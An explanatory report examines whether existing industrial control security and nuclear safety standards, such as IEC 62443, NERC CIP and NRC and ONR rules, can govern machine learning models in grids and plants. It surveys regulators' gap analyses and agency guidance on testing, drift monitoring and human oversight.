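# Can existing industrial control security standards govern machine learning components?

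## Learned models in grids and plants, and the rules they meet

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. It includes the servers and screens of a grid control centre, the controllers that open and close valves in a refinery, and the protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For decades nearly all of it ran on conventional software, in which a programmer specifies what the program should do in each situation. People wrote the security and safety rules for OT with that kind of software in mind.

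Grid and plant operators now also run learned models. A learned model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a fitting procedure has adjusted until the model's outputs match past data. Programmers still write the fitting procedure and the program around the model, but they do not write down what the model will output in a given situation.

### How a control centre builds and runs a forecast

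An electricity grid has to generate power at the moment customers use it, so control centre staff need estimates of demand, or load, hours and days ahead to decide which power stations to start. Researchers were already trying neural networks on this problem in 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Department of Energy.

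The work starts with records. For each past hour the engineers collect what they could have known beforehand (the temperature forecast, the hour, the day of the week, the load a day earlier) and what the demand turned out to be. They then choose a formula with adjustable numbers in it. If *x* stands for the inputs, *w* for the weights and *f*(*x*; *w*) for the forecast, training is a search for the weights that make the average squared error over all *N* recorded hours as small as possible:

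(1/*N*) × Σ (actual demand − *f*(*x*; *w*))²

In the simplest case the formula is a straight line. Suppose, with invented figures, that training on three summers of data gives this result:

demand = 40,000 MW + 1,200 MW × (degrees Celsius above 22)

On a day of 35 degrees the model forecasts 40,000 + 13 × 1,200 = 55,600 MW. It has two weights, and an engineer who knows the region can inspect and challenge both. A neural network replaces the line with layers of small calculations, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the result on. According to Chen and colleagues, a typical deep network has dozens of layers and millions or even billions of adjustable numbers. Its training relies on back-propagation, which works backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it, then shifts every weight a little, repeatedly. Nobody can inspect a million weights one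 at a time, so engineers judge such a model mostly by its results, usually on data they held back from training.

When the test errors look acceptable, the engineers freeze the model by saving its weights in a file and no longer changing them. Software in the control centre then loads the file, feeds in the latest weather and load readings, and displays the forecast. For example, ERCOT, the operator that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, describes two learned tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts the charge left in the grid's batteries, and the other covers large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Each tool forecasts the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day by the hour and the next week by the hour, a total of 216 values for the whole system. The forecasts update hourly. Each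 tool averages the forecasts of seven kinds of model, most of them built on decision trees. A separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

An hourly update like this refreshes the forecast and can leave the model's weights unchanged. Retraining changes the weights by fitting the model again on newer data. Engineers have to do this sooner or later because conditions move away from those in the old records, a change known as distribution shift. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, points to data centres, whose consumption follows the demand for computing and has little to do with weather or time of day, the variables forecasters have always relied on. ERCOT likewise expects to tune its models continuously, since its grid is changing, "sometimes at a very fast pace".

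Suppose several data centres have opened near the imaginary control centre, and retraining gives a base of 43,000 MW and 1,150 MW per degree. With no change to the program code, the model now gives 57,950 MW for the same 35-degree day. That is 2,350 MW more than before, roughly the output of two large reactors.

Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build models themselves, utilities that buy products containing a model, and utilities that install devices, such as smart meters, with a model on board. Large companies can test several tools on their own testbeds. Small ones mostly buy products and often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to adjust them. These buyers may never see the training data or learn that the vendor has retrained the model.

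### From forecasts to valves

Forecasting has spread well beyond research. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Anomaly detection models are fitted to normal behaviour and flag departures from it. In 2025 ERCOT was building such a tool for its electricity market, where wrong input data can produce wrong prices. Its existing checks, which follow hand-written rules, could miss an error for more than six months. Condition monitoring applies the same idea to machines, for example by estimating from sensor readings whether a transformer is due for repair. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs among current utility uses. She also reports two obstacles to wider use. Outputs are uneven, and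 one expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

Some tools go further and advise operators in real time. The US Department of Energy is funding some of these through its Genesis Mission (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). ERCOT suggests in a paper that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could read grid measurements during an emergency and recommend steps such as load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the system. ERCOT also warns that the probabilistic nature of these models limits their reliability in critical applications.

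The uses above are advisory, meaning a person reads the output and decides what to do. In closed-loop use, the output drives equipment directly. The clearest case is in chemical plants. In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that a learned controller had run a distillation process for 35 days on its own. In power systems, the natural place for closed-loop use is protection, because relays must cut off a faulty line within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the relaying committee of the engineering society IEEE, classes neural-network detection of high-impedance faults as an emerging application. These faults, such as a live wire lying on dry ground, draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay. Stewart and colleagues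 would attach conditions to autonomous protection, with a conventional fallback and manual operation in reserve, but they see room for far more automation in tasks such as writing a customer's energy report.

Whether a model is advisory or closed-loop depends on how it is installed. A load forecast is advisory when a dispatcher weighs it against experience, but the same forecast is much closer to closed-loop when scheduling software automatically uses it to start power stations. ERCOT notes that data nobody considered sensitive may also need stronger protection and backup once a model uses it for critical operating decisions.

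On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The legal definition, which Stewart and colleagues reproduce, includes machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set, so even the two-weight demand forecast arguably qualifies.

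The term "superintelligence" is awkward because AI developers use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) found in December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has adopted the new term. It tells readers in *Super Intelligence* (2026) that older references to AI mean the same systems.

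### Security and safety

The rules for OT come from two separate engineering traditions, security and functional safety. Security is about resisting attackers who deliberately steal passwords, alter files or flood networks. Functional safety is about equipment that protects people and plant, such as a valve that must open when pressure gets too high. It aims to make this equipment fail rarely, and harmlessly when it does. These failures usually come from wear, design mistakes or bad luck rather than an attack.

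The base standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which covers hazard analysis and risk reduction over a system's whole life. It assigns safety functions a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how often they are allowed to fail. The base standard for industrial security is IEC 62443, whose security levels grade how capable an attacker the system should withstand. The similar names mislead people, but the two kinds of level measure different things. A pressure cut-off with excellent reliability figures can still have a factory-default password, and strong defences on a server don't remove mistakes from the program it runs.

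Safety and security engineering overlap when an attacker reaches a safety function. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes a European draft standard for this case, prEN 50742, which would supply technical measures to prevent corruption of safety-related data and control functions. The draft supports an EU machinery regulation under which network connections must not create hazards. Engineers may still have trouble applying safety and security standards together in newer designs. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of control systems that run partly in remote data centres, concludes that neither set of standards was written for a control loop that passes through the cloud. It lists mapping such a system onto safety integrity levels and security levels as an unsolved problem.

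A bad load forecast fits neither the security nor the safety tradition well, because no attack caused the error and forecasting is not a protective function in the sense of IEC 61508.

### IEC 62443

Two bodies develop the IEC 62443 series together: the ISA99 committee of a professional association, the International Society of Automation, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical equipment. According to the trade publication Industrial Cyber, the ISA committee started the work in 2007 and the two bodies combined their efforts in 2010. The standards began in the process industries and have since spread to building automation, medical devices and transport. The IEC has recognised the series as "horizontal", meaning that it applies across technical fields. People who think the existing rules can cover learned models can cite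 that status in support.

The series has four groups of documents. The first is general and sets the vocabulary. The second covers policies and procedures: the plant owner's security programme, the handling of patches, and the duties of the contractors who install and maintain the system. The third covers whole systems, and the fourth covers the products inside them and how manufacturers develop those products. Engineers first divide the plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar risk) and conduits (the connections between zones). They then assess the risk to each zone and conduit and assign it a target security level. SL 1 means protection against accidental misuse, and SL 2 against deliberate misuse with simple means. SL 3 means protection against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and SL 4 against attackers with the same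 means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation.

Seven foundational requirements run through the whole series. Applied to the server that holds the load-forecasting model, they come to something like this:

| Foundational requirement | At the forecasting server |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | People and programs prove who they are before they connect |
| Use control | Dispatchers can read the forecast; only certain engineers can replace the weights |
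| System integrity | A check reveals whether someone has altered the program or the weight file |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read customers' load data |
| Restricted data flow | Weather data arrives by one controlled route |
| Timely response to events | Signs of an intrusion reach someone who acts on them |
| Resource availability | The forecast still arrives while an attacker floods the network |

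The level can differ from one requirement to the next, so a zone's target is a list of seven numbers. The IEC gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) for a zone where authentication, integrity and availability matter a great deal and confidentiality hardly matters. Such a target would suit many control systems. An owner who cannot meet a requirement directly, typically because the equipment is old, may use a compensating countermeasure instead.

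If the model forecasts 3,000 MW too little on a hot evening, but its weights are unaltered and nobody has touched its server, nothing in the right-hand column has gone wrong.

IEC 62443 is voluntary, but it gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract or a lawmaker refers to it. Vendors usually show compliance with a certificate. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), vendors in the ISASecure scheme pay accredited bodies such as exida, TÜV or DNV to assess their products, and plant owners make the certificate a condition of purchase. The IEC's own certification system, IECEE, certifies service providers and manufacturers' development processes as well as complete control systems and components. A vendor that fails an assessment loses sales but pays no fine unless another law imposes one.

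### The NERC CIP standards

Companies that break reliability standards on the North American grid can be fined. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability standards mandatory for the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network and the larger power stations connected to it. The law gives the drafting to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded non-profit body, and the final decision to a federal agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC develops each standard with industry experts, industry representatives vote on it, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a given subject. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that FERC did this in July 2026 for data centres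 and other large computing loads.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the security part of these rules. Companies first sort their BES Cyber Systems, the computers whose loss or misuse would quickly affect the bulk electric system, into high, medium and low impact. Other standards cover staff vetting and training, network perimeters, locked rooms, patching, incident reports, recovery plans and purchases from suppliers. One requires companies to keep a baseline record of the installed software, open ports and patches on their more important systems, and to check every change against it. How much of this applies to the forecasting model depends on how the company classifies the computer it runs on.

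NERC's standards bind the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system, but not the firms that sell them software. Six regional organisations audit compliance on NERC's behalf, and the maximum penalty exceeds $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement with one utility over 127 violations.

These rules already affect where learned models can run. ERCOT lists them among its obstacles to machine learning, because training needs heavy computation that other industries rent from cloud providers, and NERC may need to revise its definitions before critical grid systems can move to the cloud. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities have adopted cloud services faster because regulators watch them less closely. The Idaho white paper finds no widespread regulation of AI use in the electric sector and expects standards to lag behind adoption.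 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a Department of Energy inquiry, concentrates on the benefits AI could bring to grid reliability.

The CIP standards and IEC 62443 are both meant to keep intruders out, limit the damage if one gets in, and ensure that the software on a machine is the software its owner approved. Neither was designed to judge whether a program's answer is right. That omission matters less for conventional software, because a company can test the program against its specification once and then rely on change control to keep it as tested. But the approved version of a learned model can be faulty, or can become faulty later without any change to the file.

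### The nuclear rules

In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations have the force of law for anyone who holds a licence to build or run a nuclear plant. NRC staff also publish regulatory guides, which describe methods they will accept for meeting the regulations. A company may propose a different method but must show that it is as good. Many of the guides endorse IEEE standards. Inspectors check compliance, and the NRC can fine a company, refuse a change to its licence or order a reactor to shut down.

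The strictest rules apply to "safety-related" equipment, which operators rely on to shut down a reactor and keep it safe. In 1999 the NRC wrote IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems, into its regulations. A group of regulatory guides covers the requirements, verification, testing and configuration management of safety software. Verification here means documentary evidence, at each stage of development, that the program meets its specification. Reviewers also worry about common-cause failure, in which one software error disables several supposedly independent safety channels at once because they all run the same code.

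Regulatory Guide 1.152, on programmable devices in safety systems, covers protecting the software from tampering during development and operation. A 2009 regulation also requires nuclear plants to defend their digital systems against cyber attack, including systems used for security and emergency response. An owner who wanted to put a learned model into a reactor's protection system would therefore have to show both that nobody can interfere with it and that it gives the correct output. Showing that the output is correct requires a specification of the correct output for every input.

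Outside the United States, many regulators and suppliers work from the IEC's nuclear standards. IEC 61513 covers instrumentation and control systems as a whole. IEC 60880 covers software for the functions most important to safety and includes provisions on software security. IEC 62138 covers software for less critical functions, and IEC 62645 covers cyber security. Like IEC 62443, these standards are binding only if a national regulator or a licence requires them.

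A model that forecasts load or monitors a turbine-hall pump for vibration would normally fall well outside the safety-related category. The NRC nonetheless expects the technology to move closer to plant operations. It includes AI-enabled monitoring systems among the developments it is preparing for. It also held a public workshop on the technical and regulatory issues in September 2026 and has commissioned an assessment of gaps in its own rules.

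Regulators and engineers disagree about whether standards written for conventional software can govern components whose behaviour comes from data. Some hold that the existing rules are enough, because a learned model is software running on computers that the rules already cover. Others accept the rules as a foundation but want new requirements for what they leave out, such as the data a model comes from and its performance after installation. Still others would keep learned models out of the most critical functions, at least until someone shows that they meet the same standard of proof as conventional safety software.

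## The view that existing rules are enough

People who think the existing rules can govern learned models usually point to the wording of those rules. A rule can require a specific device, such as a relief valve of a certain size on a pressure vessel, and a learned controller can't comply with that. A rule can also set a goal, by requiring the owner to keep the vessel below a certain pressure and to show how. That rule applies to a learned controller without amendment, and the owner has to prove as much about the controller as about a valve.

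Much of British safety law sets goals in this way. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces it in refineries and chemical plants, mostly under a 1974 act that lets employers choose how to meet its goals. HSE says this makes the law "applicable regardless of the technology being used". An employer whose machine learning model could affect someone's safety must already assess the risk, including the risk of cyber attack, and reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

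Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reasons the same way. ONR (2024) describes its framework as goal-setting and technology neutral, and concludes that "AI is subject to the same regulatory principles as any other technology". The site owner remains legally accountable even when a supplier does the work, so an owner who cannot find out how a supplier trained a model still has to justify using it.

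ONR also addresses the worry that nobody can explain what goes on inside a network with a million weights. It expects an explanation in proportion to the safety claim. If a model monitors a pump for unusual vibration and the pump already has a conventional cut-out, the owner only has to show that nothing dangerous would follow if the model failed. If the model itself performed the safety-critical function, ONR would expect a much fuller explanation. Engineers can already limit the damage from an unreliable part by adding an independent system or several layers of protection, and these methods work whatever the cause of the failure.

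This is a good argument wherever a conventional device can do the same job as the model. It is weaker for tasks like detecting high-impedance faults, which ordinary relays miss. If a learned detector overlooks such a fault, the line is no worse protected than before. But if the detector trips a healthy line, customers lose power, and a conventional relay next to it can't prevent that.

American nuclear rules are more detailed than British ones, but NRC staff make a similar case. Scott Burnell, a spokesman, said in Fierce Network's *AI + Nuclear* that the agency's framework protects safety and security through "any modifications or changes, including those involving AI". According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, the agency evaluates how a company uses a tool within an activity it already oversees, and does not regulate AI as a technology in its own right. The Canadian,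 British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) also include the use of existing engineering principles among their joint recommendations.

### The NRC's gap assessment

The NRC has also checked the claim against its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, according to the agency. Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a non-profit contractor in Texas, did the analysis. The review began in June 2023, and the NRC published the results in October 2024.

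SwRI started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations, as Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, explains in its account of the work. The analysts put three questions to each guide. Could a company use AI within the guide's scope? Was the guide flexible enough to allow it? Did it give adequate guidance for evaluating the AI? They found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most one in seven. The others do not all count in favour of the existing rules, since a guide presumably stayed off the list if AI had no obvious use within its scope. SwRI sorted the gaps into eight categories:

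| Category | What SwRI found |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does a task that an AI system could do |
| Special computations | AI could do technical calculations, but the guides give too little help in evaluating them |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI systems may need extra tests before start-up, including tests of malfunctions, fail-safe behaviour and cyber security |
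| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides on clean air and low radiation in control rooms protect staff; with few or no staff, they might focus on equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people carry out the recurring checks; this category contains the most guides |
| Software for safety-related applications | The guides are adequate, but complementary guidance may be needed |
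| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve for certified professionals some work that language models could support, such as tracking rules and writing reports |
| Training and human factors | If AI takes over some of the operators' work, it is unclear what they should train for and whether they need a switch to take back control |

SwRI saw the main potential for conflict in rules that involve people, whether explicitly or by implication. Suppose a guide requires that "the technician compares the gauge with a reference instrument and records any difference". A model with a camera could do both, and the guide does not forbid it. But a technician would also notice a cracked glass or a puddle under the pipe and tell somebody. The guide's writers had no reason to include those checks because they assumed a technician would do the work. If a model replaced the technician, the plant could lose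 those checks even if the model followed every written instruction.

SwRI found that most NRC regulations avoid an outright conflict because they require only that someone or something complete an action. Supporters of the existing rules can fairly cite this as evidence that the rules are neutral. In some cases, though, the rules may not mention a person only because nothing else could have done the work when regulators wrote them.

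SwRI judged the guides on developing, controlling and buying safety-related software adequate for AI as well as for other programs. This finding gives the view its strongest support, because these guides are the strictest and apply where a mistake would matter most. It is plausible for much of what the guides cover. A plant owner can record the versions of a weight file, restrict who may change it and audit its supplier, just as with program code.

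SwRI also listed features of AI that may require extending the guides and software standards. Machine learning depends on large amounts of data, so someone has to establish that the data are good enough and represent the different states of the plant. Because an AI system can always produce an anomalous output, a fail-safe design must recognise inputs very different from the development data, catch anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading. These are large additions, since they concern whether the system's answers are right. Lamb's NRC memo, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, calls the category "updates to software guides for AI-specific risks", which sounds much less settled than "adequate".

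Even if a guide is adequate for AI, a learned model may not be able to meet it. The owner would still have to verify the program against a specification, and the guide could be adequate because it leads reviewers to reject a model.

SwRI then searched the regulations for conflicts. In general they do not prescribe how a company does its calculations, which leaves room for learned models. One exception is the modelling of emergency core cooling, the system that sends water into a reactor that has lost its normal coolant. The other is fracture toughness, a material's resistance to crack growth, which matters because years of radiation make the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle. In both cases the regulations call for physics-based models with particular attributes. A network that had only learned to predict temperatures from past results would not qualify on its own, however small its errors,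 so a company would need an exemption or a change in the regulation to rely on it alone.

### Allowing a method and judging it

The NRC has kept to its conclusion since then. In February 2025 Matt Dennis, the data scientist who leads this work at the agency, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. He added that the question becomes more nuanced when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable and interpretable. On its website, updated in November 2026, the NRC still calls the framework "generally sufficient", but says clarification or guidance may help in targeted areas.

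The agency can consistently maintain that its rules are sufficient while acknowledging that it has written none for AI, if the rules really are technology neutral. The columnist Steve Saunders sees a contradiction and compares the agency's position to Schrödinger's cat in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*. A better objection is that a rule can allow a learned model and still give a reviewer no way to judge it.

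SwRI's own findings support that objection. Its analysts considered the existing guidance on special computations generally insufficient for evaluating calculations that use AI. A likely example is the calculation of critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which boiling water suddenly stops cooling a fuel rod properly. Researchers are already trying machine learning on it. According to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, a Westinghouse engineer presented in September 2025 the first results from an international benchmark.

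Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains such a model on 8,000 laboratory measurements and tests it on 2,000 others. The average error is 3% on the training data and 3.2% on the test data. Comparing the two is standard practice, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Similar errors are a good sign, because a model that had only memorised its training data would do much worse on the test data. The reviewer still has to decide whether the measurements cover the pressures and flows of the accident in question. A few errors may also be as large as 20% even though the average is about 3%, and the company needs a safety margin that allows for them. If the company had used an equation derived from physics, the reviewer could at least examine the assumptions behind it.

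This uncertainty hurts companies too. Dennis (2025) observed in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, a presentation to the NRC's September workshop, that without guidance both applicants and evaluators struggle to tell whether an application is complete. A company may then go without a useful tool because it cannot estimate how much evidence the regulator will want. In Britain, ONR has a similar concern that preconceived ideas of what a regulator will accept can keep companies using older, less effective methods.

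### Guidance without new regulations

Supporters of the existing rules can reply that guidance would solve this problem without changes to the regulations. A regulatory guide is easier to revise than a regulation and less binding. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory review, *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, favours this route as the best way to encourage AI development without adding regulatory uncertainty.

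SwRI recommended it as well. Its analysts thought that a few new guides on cross-cutting issues might be more practical than adding statements about AI to dozens of old ones. They proposed guidance on data quality, systematic testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design in safety systems, and the testing and documentation of computations and predictions. They also suggested that the NRC study the work of other federal agencies and run a pilot programme.

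An NRC working group then considered nine options, which Dennis presented at the 2025 workshop. The group preferred five, including a staff technical report, interim guidance for reviewers, a desk guide for staff and a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It thought each technical area should choose the format that suits it, since a desk guide might help an inspector but would be no use to someone writing a plant's cyber security plan. Its four least preferred options were to revise the guides one by one, rely on consensus AI standards, start writing new regulations, and change nothing.

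The staff who examined the question most closely rejected new regulations, but they also marked down the option of changing nothing. "Existing rules are enough" fairly summarizes their opinion of the regulations, but not of the guides, which reviewers and applicants rely on for detail.

British findings are similar. Researchers commissioned by ONR in 2021 found that its principles were strong but that the associated guidance would need interpretation and additional rationale to apply meaningfully to machine learning. ONR (2026) reports on a later exercise, in which more than 20 people from ten organisations spent seven months on examples of models that interpret images. They concluded that Britain's outcome-focused framework is "well-suited to accommodating AI", though ONR does not treat this as a formal regulatory position. The participants also drew lessons on how to provide appropriate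 assurance for AI, which ONR will share with the industry.

Relying on guidance is difficult in practice because somebody has to work out what the guidance should contain. Many existing NRC guides endorse a ready-made engineering standard, but for AI the NRC mostly cannot do this. Dennis (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, told a symposium that the existing AI standards of professional societies do not readily address the gaps that SwRI found. NRC staff have been working with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories on a paper exercise in evaluating a learned condition-monitoring system, and they discussed a draft report in March 2026. In November 2026, two years after the SwRI assessment, the NRC was still describing the assessment's findings as a foundation for "potential updates to guidance".

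Regulators have also had few chances to test their rules on the hardest cases. Burnell told Fierce Network in autumn 2024 that the NRC had received no applications to use AI in safety-related roles. In April 2024, ONR knew of no AI performing critical safety or security functions in Britain's civil nuclear sector. The NRC working group based its ranking partly on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology, so its low ranking of new regulations could change when a company proposes a more ambitious use.

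The argument that technology-neutral rules already cover machine learning is weaker outside nuclear regulation, because a neutral rule covers only the goal it sets. British safety law aims to protect people, so an employer has to deal with a model's dangerous outputs whatever causes them. IEC 62443 and the NERC CIP standards are also neutral, but their goal is security, so they don't cover bad forecasts from a model that nobody has tampered with. New guidance could not close this gap, because guidance explains how to meet existing requirements, and neither set of standards requires forecasts to be accurate.

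## The views that the rules need additions or exclusions

Some people would have regulators and standards bodies extend the existing rules with duties on training data, testing, monitoring after installation and human oversight. Others would bar learned models from some functions, at least for now. The two views are compatible, and several government agencies have argued for both additions and exclusions.

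### What nine security agencies ask for

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025, has the most detailed list of additions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part.

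The agencies focus on machine learning, large language models and AI agents (programs that act on their own). They add that owners may also apply the advice to traditional statistical modelling, such as linear regression. For example, the advice is mainly meant for a control centre that forecasts demand with a neural network, but one that uses linear regression may also apply it.

The advice has four principles, none of which replaces an existing rule. Owners should understand AI and its particular risks, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies want owners to include AI in their existing risk assessments and security controls, and to test it as they would any other new OT system.

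Under the second principle, an owner should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace parts too early. A missed failure would probably cost more, so even the agencies' example assessment looks incomplete.

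The agencies also ask owners to understand a model's false alarms in relation to how common real faults are. Suppose a utility checks 1,000 machines a month and two are about to fail. A model that catches both but also flags 1% of the healthy machines raises about ten false alarms and two real ones. Staff who find nothing wrong in five of every six alarms may stop looking carefully.

The agencies use "drift" to mean the loss of accuracy that distribution shift causes, for example after a change in the production process. They tell owners to log inputs and outputs, set bounds for safe behaviour and decide in advance when to switch back to a system without AI. For a maintenance model, they suggest statistical process control, a technique from factory quality control that flags values far outside the usual range. If predicted downtime is normally about 20 hours a month with a standard deviation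 of 3, the check might flag anything below 11 or above 29. This would catch a model that suddenly predicts 60 hours, but not one that misses a new kind of bearing wear and keeps predicting 20. To find that error, someone has to compare the predictions with what later happened to the machines. The agencies ask for this only in general terms, when they tell owners to keep validating a model's accuracy.

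Much of the advice concerns vendors, because some OT devices now arrive with a model built in. The agencies want contracts that make vendors disclose a product's AI features and explain where the models are hosted. Contracts should also limit what the vendor does with plant data and let the operator switch AI features off. A vendor should also tell customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This last duty goes beyond the ordinary security practice of disclosing weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, because a model may give bad advice without having such a weakness.

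The agencies' contract terms do not include notice that a model has been retrained. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a vendor's model update can change how a tool behaves without changing the baseline that the CIP standards require, so a utility's change process may never detect the update. Small utilities may not get any of these contract terms because, as Idaho National Laboratory found, they have little bargaining power.

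The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Staff therefore have to keep their manual skills, and they should know how to check a model against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound and feel of a machine. Incident response plans should cover the failure of an AI system as well as attacks on one. Under this advice, the demand forecast that is 3,000 MW too low on a hot evening could count as an incident even though nobody has attacked the system.

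The document has no legal force. The agencies state that it imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary.

### The three nuclear regulators

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published their joint position a year earlier, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), which CNSC dates to September 5, 2024. The regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the system does without a person. The second criterion closely follows the distinction between advisory and closed-loop use.

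| | A person can check the output first | The system acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would have little or no effect on safety | Most flexibility for the operator | The operator must maintain the model and control changes, because there is less time to correct a fault |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Outputs need robust verification; an example is a tool that helps design or maintain safety systems | The AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must limit the damage; an example is AI-optimised control and protection |

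A use of AI can be riskier than it looks. The regulators describe an AI system that studies turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine is not a reactor safety system, but poorer maintenance could make it trip more often, and some of those trips would shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems.

Like the security agencies, the regulators start from existing rules, suggesting that IEC 60880 and its American counterpart, IEEE 7-4.3.2, may apply to AI or at least serve as a starting point. They acknowledge that nobody wrote the existing standards and guidance with AI in mind, so they propose that the plant operator do a gap analysis. An operator that wants an AI adviser in a control room, for example, would collect the standards on control rooms, software safety and the classification of systems, find where they do not fit the adviser, and deal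 with the remaining risk another way. This analysis covers one system at a time, at the operator's expense, whereas Southwest Research Institute's assessment for the NRC looked for gaps across a whole set of guides.

The regulators say a basic difficulty in dealing with the remaining risk is that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Safety engineers rely on such figures. For example, if a pressure trip fails once in 100 demands and an independent relief valve fails once in 1,000, both fail together about once in 100,000 demands. If a learned model with an unknown failure rate replaces the trip, the cautious choice is to assume that the model always fails. Engineers can then claim only the valve's failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the plant needs another conventional layer to regain its original level of protection.

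The regulators think extra testing does not solve this, because most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They would rather get that assurance from conventional systems that limit the model's inputs and outputs. For instance, a learned controller that adjusts the water supply to a boiler might sit behind a simple limiter that blocks any flow outside 95% to 105% of normal. An engineer can analyse the limiter fully, but must still show that every flow within those limits is safe in every state of the plant, including start-up and shutdown.

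The regulators add duties that continue after installation. They say operators should consider automated monitoring for drift, because evidence of good performance can quickly become obsolete. Operators should also be careful about retraining a model, which can introduce new errors, and about moving it to a new place. A camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building may perform differently in a room full of safety-related equipment if it wasn't trained on such rooms.

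The nuclear regulators give human oversight more attention than the security agencies do. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but they usually cannot do this with a learned model. Some may distrust the model and second-guess everything it does, while others may trust it so much that they stop checking it and are no longer an effective backup. The regulators therefore want designers to work out how an operator learns that intervention is necessary, how control passes from the AI to a person, and when the AI can take it back.

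This paper has even less formal standing than the security agencies' guidance, since the regulators say it is neither requirements nor guidance. If one of them accepts a system, the other two are not bound to do the same. In *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (ONR, 2024), the British regulator says the aim is to enable operators to deploy AI where it is safe and secure to do so.

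NERC published a white paper in November 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, which keep supply and demand equal from minute to minute. The paper is advisory, so a utility risks no fine for ignoring it.

### Uses that the agencies advise against

Both sets of agencies would also keep AI out of some uses, at least for now. CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information, which operators may then rely on.

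The sentence is somewhat ambiguous. Invented information is mostly a risk with generative models, which produce text or other content, while doubts about reliability apply to any learned model. Elsewhere the agencies describe small pre-trained models that run on modern plant controllers, and list "maintaining a known safe state" among the models' tasks, which sounds like a safety decision or something close to it. The most natural reading is that the agencies advise strongly against language models in this role and urge caution with other kinds.

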